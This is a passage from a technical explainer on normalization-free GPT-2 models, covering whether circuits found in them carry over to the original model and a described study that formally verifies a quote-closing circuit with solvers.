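There is some evidence that the three versions are similar. The same neurons have the weights of entropy neurons in all of them, and the weakest directions of the unembedding are nearly the same, though fine-tuning makes the effective null space slightly smaller. Patching results on the indirect-object task are also similar, which suggests that information about the names is in the same layers and positions. But these experiments patched whole residual stream vectors, so they don't show whether the same heads move that information.

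Neurons can also keep similar weights after losing their function. Searching the normalization-free GPT-2 medium for entropy neurons by their weights will find neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144, although they no longer have a measurable effect there. Once the final scale was constant, the prediction loss barely depended on these weights, so minimizing it hardly changed them. Conversely, ablating neurons in the normalization-free model will miss a mechanism that operates in the original.

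Direct logit attribution is exact in a normalization-free model, but a head may not have the same effect in the original. To decide which model to use for attribution, a researcher could measure each head's effect in the original with the normalization scale recomputed, then check whether the frozen-scale estimate from the original or the exact effect in the normalization-free model is closer to it. If fine-tuning changed the heads' effects by more than freezing the scale distorts them, the frozen-scale estimate would be closer.

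For now, a circuit found in a normalization-free model is best treated as a hypothesis about the original. Researchers can test it by repeating the ablations or patches in the original, with live normalization scales, and checking whether the same components matter. Circuits that involve attention to the first token or the model's confidence are the least likely to transfer, because the two models are known to differ in these respects. A circuit that copies a name from one position to another is more likely to transfer, though the sizes of its effects may change.

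### What exact linearity makes possible

A normalization-free model can also be useful even if it provides no evidence about the original. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses one to prove statements about a circuit instead of supporting them with examples. The proofs use the methods of solvers, programs that either find values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or establish that none exist. To prove that a circuit always follows a simple rule, one uses the solver to search for an input on which the circuit's output differs from the rule's. If no such input exists, the circuit follows the rule on every input under consideration.

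Solvers handle linear arithmetic with a limited number of cases well, but square roots and products of unknown numbers are much harder. Layer normalization, softmax and GPT-2's smooth activation function are therefore all obstacles. To address this, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax in place of softmax and LeakyReLU in place of the smooth activation function. Sparsemax is piecewise linear and often gives tokens exactly zero attention. LeakyReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. The model's loss on OpenWebText was 3.197, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained in the same setup.

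Somani then replaced the 25 scales one after another with constants during 5,000 further training steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. The constants grew with depth, from about 0.03 in early layers to 0.30 near the output. The final loss was 3.206, only 0.0087 higher than before. This increase isn't directly comparable to the gaps of 0.034 and 0.067 for GPT-2 small, which were measured against a control with the same amount of fine-tuning. Somani's baseline had no extra training, so removing normalization probably raises the loss by more than 0.0087. On a second dataset, WikiText-103, the normalization-free model did better than its source, and Somani notes that the additional training may partly explain this.

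With a constant final scale, each logit is a fixed linear function of the final residual stream vector $x$, plus a bias. Suppose the circuit prefers token $y$ to token $t$ by a margin $m_{y,t}$. If every entry of $x$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $u_y - u_t$, where $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the tokens' rows in the folded unembedding. Some change reaches this limit exactly, so the largest change that can never alter the choice is

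$$\rho = \min_{t\neq y}\frac{m_{y,t}}{\sum_i |u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}|}.$$

For example, if $u_y - u_t = (2, -1, 1)$ and the margin is 0.2, then $\rho = 0.2/4 = 0.05$. Changing the entries by $(-0.05, 0.05, -0.05)$ brings the margin to zero.

This calculation would sometimes be possible even with a live scale. In a model without an output bias, the scale can't change the ranking of the tokens, so one could use the margin before the division. This doesn't apply to GPT-2, which has an output bias.

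Somani also tried BandNorm, a piecewise linear substitute for LayerNorm. At GPT-2 scale, training with it from scratch raised the loss by 0.184. It made proofs less reliable, because a small change to the vector can move BandNorm from one linear piece to another, and the verifier then returns "unknown". In a tiny model with about 8,000 parameters, this happened for half of the 128 inputs in each of two tasks, even when entries changed by only 0.001, although no change altered the model's choice. A version retrained without normalization passed for changes of up to 0.01.

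The largest proof concerns a circuit that closes quotation marks. The model must choose a single or double closing quote to match the opening one, and the proof compares only the logits of these two tokens. Somani first searched the normalization-free model for a small circuit that did this. A circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, but its one error disproves the claim that it always works. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit without errors included all 144 attention heads.

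Somani therefore built a circuit instead of looking for one. Somani replaced the learned attention patterns of two heads with short programs that select tokens by their identity and position, then retrained only these heads' value and output matrices. A new search showed that one of the heads was unnecessary. The finished circuit connects the embedding to the first MLP, that MLP to head 7.11 (layer 7, head 11), and that head to the logits.

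For any given prompt, the program determines the attention pattern, and exact arithmetic determines the sign of each MLP neuron's input. The rest of the circuit is then linear, so Somani could calculate its logits as exact fractions. Somani verified four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The circuit always chooses the right quote, and changes to irrelevant content don't affect its choice. Each connection is necessary, since deleting any one changes the choice on 640 prompts. Changing every entry of the last vector by up to 0.01 never alters the choice. The smallest value of $\rho$ was 0.0151, and the median was 0.0226.

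The proof applies only to these 1,280 prompts. Somani used the same prompts to choose the programs, retrain the heads and verify the result, so the proof doesn't show that the circuit works on new text. The solver also found that the circuit fails on an input outside this set. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its answers. The proof adds exact arithmetic and covers the infinitely many possible changes to the final vector.

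Removing normalization wasn't enough, because ordinary attention also multiplies queries by keys. Somani found that solvers couldn't handle these products at GPT-2's width, so the programs were necessary too. Installing them and retraining the heads raised the model's loss by about 0.036, roughly four times the reported increase from removing normalization. The verified circuit is therefore part of a model that Somani modified twice, and Somani doesn't claim that the unmodified model closes quotes this way.

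The model also has other ways to close quotes. Before Somani installed the programs, ablating both heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct. The finished circuit can't do the task without head 7.11, although the ablation result alone would make both heads seem almost irrelevant. When removing a component does little damage, this shows that the rest of the model can compensate, and the same applies to GPT-2's live scales.
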